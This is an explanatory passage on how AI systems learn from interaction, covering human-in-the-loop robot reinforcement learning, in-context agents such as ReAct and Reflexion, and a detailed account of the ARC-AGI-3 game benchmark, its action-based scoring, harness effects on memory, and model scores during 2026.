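Robots are slow, and a bad attempt can break something, so corrections from a person are especially valuable. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which combines demonstrations, corrections and reward. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task, and a small classifier learns to detect from camera images whether the task is done. The robot then practises for reward while the person watches and takes over when it gets stuck.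 The system learns from stored experience, as DQN does, and takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections.

Most tasks, such as plugging a memory module into a motherboard, took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice and ended with success rates at or close to 100%. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as cloned policies and worked 1.8 times as fast. Each policy could do only the task it had practised. It used a vision network pretrained on ordinary images but no language model, so a robot can learn a single precise movement quickly without pretrained language knowledge.

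Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, took a related approach with its vision-language-action model π*0.6 in 2025. The model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by a person who takes over remotely. A second network estimates how close each moment is to success, and a text label marks each action as "better" or "worse" than expected. Corrections always get the "better" label. The model trains on all the labeled data, and when the robot is in use, the model is prompted with the "better" label to produce actions of that kind. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them as if they were good, the problem that spoiled the bug-fixing agents' data. The company reported success rates above 90% on tasks that included making espresso and assembling boxes, with at most about half as many failures as before.

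### How much comes from the model and how much from the teacher

In the bug-fixing experiments, the pretrained 4-billion-parameter student fixed 11.2% of the bugs. Copying the teacher added 11.7 points, and the alternating method added another 4.4. For the household agent, the pretrained model alone reached 25.0%, imitation added 55.5 points, and early experience added about 5 more. By this count, most of the improvement came from demonstrations and the rest from training on the agent's own states.

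The count understates the contribution of pretraining, because the demonstrations work only on a model that can already read code and English. Separating the contributions of pretraining and demonstrations would require training the same networks from random parameters on the same demonstrations, which none of these experiments did. In the closest earlier comparison, on VirtualHome, pretraining added 11 points on new combinations of familiar things and nothing on familiar tasks.

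The models that wrote the corrections, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also pretrained, so part of any gain from their demonstrations comes from what a larger model had already learned from text and from its own reward training. PrefixRL is the clearest exception. Its Llama model improved without an outside expert by learning from solutions it had found itself, but only after making enough attempts to solve every problem at least once.

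## Learning an unfamiliar environment without retraining

A language model can also learn from interaction while its parameters stay fixed. Before each action, it reads a record of its earlier actions and their results. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the text a model reads before it answers is its *context*.

The agent that searches the 20-step lock in order works without changing any parameters. It only needs to remember the last sequence it tried and the step where it failed. A language model could keep this in one line of notes, because the last sequence contains every earlier correction.

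### Examples and notes in the prompt

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a fixed language model, given one or two worked examples in its prompt, alternates between writing a short thought, such as where it might find an egg, and taking an action. On the unseen household tasks of ALFWorld, ReAct solved 71% with the best of six prompts, about twice as many as BUTLER, which had learned from a programmed expert. On WebShop, an online shopping task, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 29% for agents trained by imitation on about a thousand human recordings, whether or not they then received reinforcement learning.

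Putting examples in the prompt mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. GPT-2, a much smaller model, solved 95% of the same unseen tasks after being fine-tuned on all 3,553 ALFWorld demonstrations.

ReAct did not learn from its failures. Reflexion, a 2023 extension, had the agent write a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. This raised the number of household tasks completed to 130 of 134 within 12 attempts.

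These agents had already learned in pretraining what fridges and shopping carts are for. To measure how many interactions a model needs to learn new rules, researchers have to test it on rules that could not have been in its training data.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small games for this purpose. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nothing happens between moves. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player could learn in earlier ones.

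Nobody explains the rules or the goal to the players. The prompt to a language model starts "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise describes only how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys. Players need only very general knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide. This kind of knowledge was also the most useful in the earlier study of how people learn a platform game. To make lucky wins rare, the designers required that random play solve each level, except the easy first ones, at most once in 10,000 tries.

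Developers can practise on 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models. The private games are harder and have mostly different rules.

### How the score counts actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If a person completes a level in 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Thinking, writing notes and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can use any amount of computation to save an action. To limit costs, the official tests stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline, so the agent that needed 100 would not finish. Later levels have more weight, and an agent that completes only four of a game's five levels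 gets at most two-thirds of the points. Beating the baseline earns a bonus that can make up for a slow level, so an agent can score 100% without beating it on every level.

The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once, usually about ten per game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it was originally set by the second-best player on each level. The foundation switched to the median player because one lucky run could determine the baseline. The change raised scores by about half a point. The foundation's later comparisons of models with people also use the median.

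This median counts only people who completed the level, so it is a demanding standard. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 recorded plays (42%) of the public games. In one game all ten players finished, and in another only two of 14 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

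### Why the first models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. About a month later, the next generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of these two models and finds that they usually noticed what a single action did but didn't turn it into a rule for the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container first and then pour.

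The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those. Here pretrained knowledge was misleading, like the lock's labels. Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, but the model never gave up its theory.

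### What the model is allowed to remember

A language model plays a game through a *harness*, a program that shows it the screen, carries out its moves and controls what stays in its context. In-context learning depends heavily on the harness, because the model can no longer use anything the harness deletes.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, the highest score at the time. OpenAI investigated why the score was so low and found two causes in the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each, and many levels take more.

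OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. With the same parameters, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but the foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests.

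### From 30% to nearly 100%

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness on 24 July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model solved five public games that no earlier model had beaten. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

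Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The later figures for the standard harness come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

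| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness, % | Provider's harness, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably Anthropic's own, since the standard one gave 81.2%.

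With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it learned these games from less interaction than people did. Before the launch, the foundation expected that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. Programs that search by brute force still need many more, but language models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

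Memory improved scores more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting.

### Writing down the rules

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record where the player was, that it carried nothing, and which way it faced. In another it wrote its plan as an ordered list of parts to lengthen or shorten. ARC Prize describes these notes as a small symbolic model of the game. They serve the same purpose as the Atari agents' world models, but the language model builds its model from a few dozen observations and writes it as text.

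Some agents write the rules as a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that an agent can run such a program as often as it likes without using up actions in the game. But the program can be wrong, and an unknown game usually provides no way to confirm that it is complete, so agents commonly check it against every move so far. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists reported scores between 99% and 100% for three agents that test their rules in similar ways, all from July 2026, before Astra.

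Those scores are self-reported and cover only the public games, which designers can study while they build the agent, so they may not reflect how well it handles unfamiliar games. In the ARC-AGI-3 report, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Even with correct rules, an agent still has to plan its actions well. *Schema* (2026) describes a level on which the agent's program correctly reproduced all 252 recorded moves it was checked against. The agent took 233 actions when it worked out its route by hand and 65 when it used the program to plan ahead.

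Smaller models can learn this way too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Without any training on the test games, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition. However, one of the competition entries used parameters from earlier reinforcement learning.

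### Is changing the parameters slower?

Learning through reinforcement learning updates usually takes far more interaction than learning by reading a record, but not always. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, compared the two on recordings of people playing 20 of the public games. They identified 69 recurring rules, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it, and counted how many times a model had to see each rule applied before it could predict the effect.

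Their own model, WARC, has only 35 million parameters. It first trained on other ARC-AGI-3 games. In a new game, it made 20 small updates after every move, training on what it had seen so far. They counted a rule as learned once a model's average accuracy on the cells the rule changes stayed at 70% or more. WARC learned half of the rules within 36 occurrences and 62% within 100. Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model that read the same recordings in its context, was the best of the alternatives but learned less than half as many rules as WARC.

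WARC had to update its parameters, since it learned few rules when they were frozen. But updating was not enough on its own, since two other world models that also trained after every move did badly.

WARC had the advantage of practice on similar games, and Qwen3.8-Flash is far from the strongest language model. The test also only required predicting the next screen cell by cell, which a player doesn't need to do perfectly, and didn't involve choosing actions. The result still weakens the idea that in-context learning is sample-efficient because it avoids training. WARC and Astra both learn from everything on the screen and start from a great deal of earlier training.

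### What the action count leaves out

The score counts only actions in the new game, so it leaves out Astra's pretraining and all the reinforcement learning OpenAI had already done. The people who played the games also had prior experience, so the comparison is a fair test of how fast each learns a new game, but it doesn't measure how much total experience each needed to learn that fast.

Opus 5's training may have included puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, though nothing shows that Anthropic trained it on such puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it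 did worse than its predecessor in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad game may be an isolated setback and that the results don't rule out a broad improvement in reasoning. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though smaller. A model that knows the rules before its first move has recognised the game instead of learning it, but scoring by action count doesn't distinguish the two. The private games make recognition harder, but a developer can still generate many similar ones and train on them. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks.

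The 99.9% run also had a hidden computing cost of $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, mostly for their time.

ARC Prize describes the games' rules and goals as deterministic and closed-ended, which also makes them easier to learn from than many environments. As with the lock, a single observation can settle what an action does, and a short note about it remains true. If a correct lever jammed one time in twenty, the agent could not conclude from one failure that it had pulled the wrong lever, and its note would sometimes lead it to change a correct one. Live websites have this problem because a page can fail to load for reasons unrelated to the agent's click. They can also change after the agent has written its notes.
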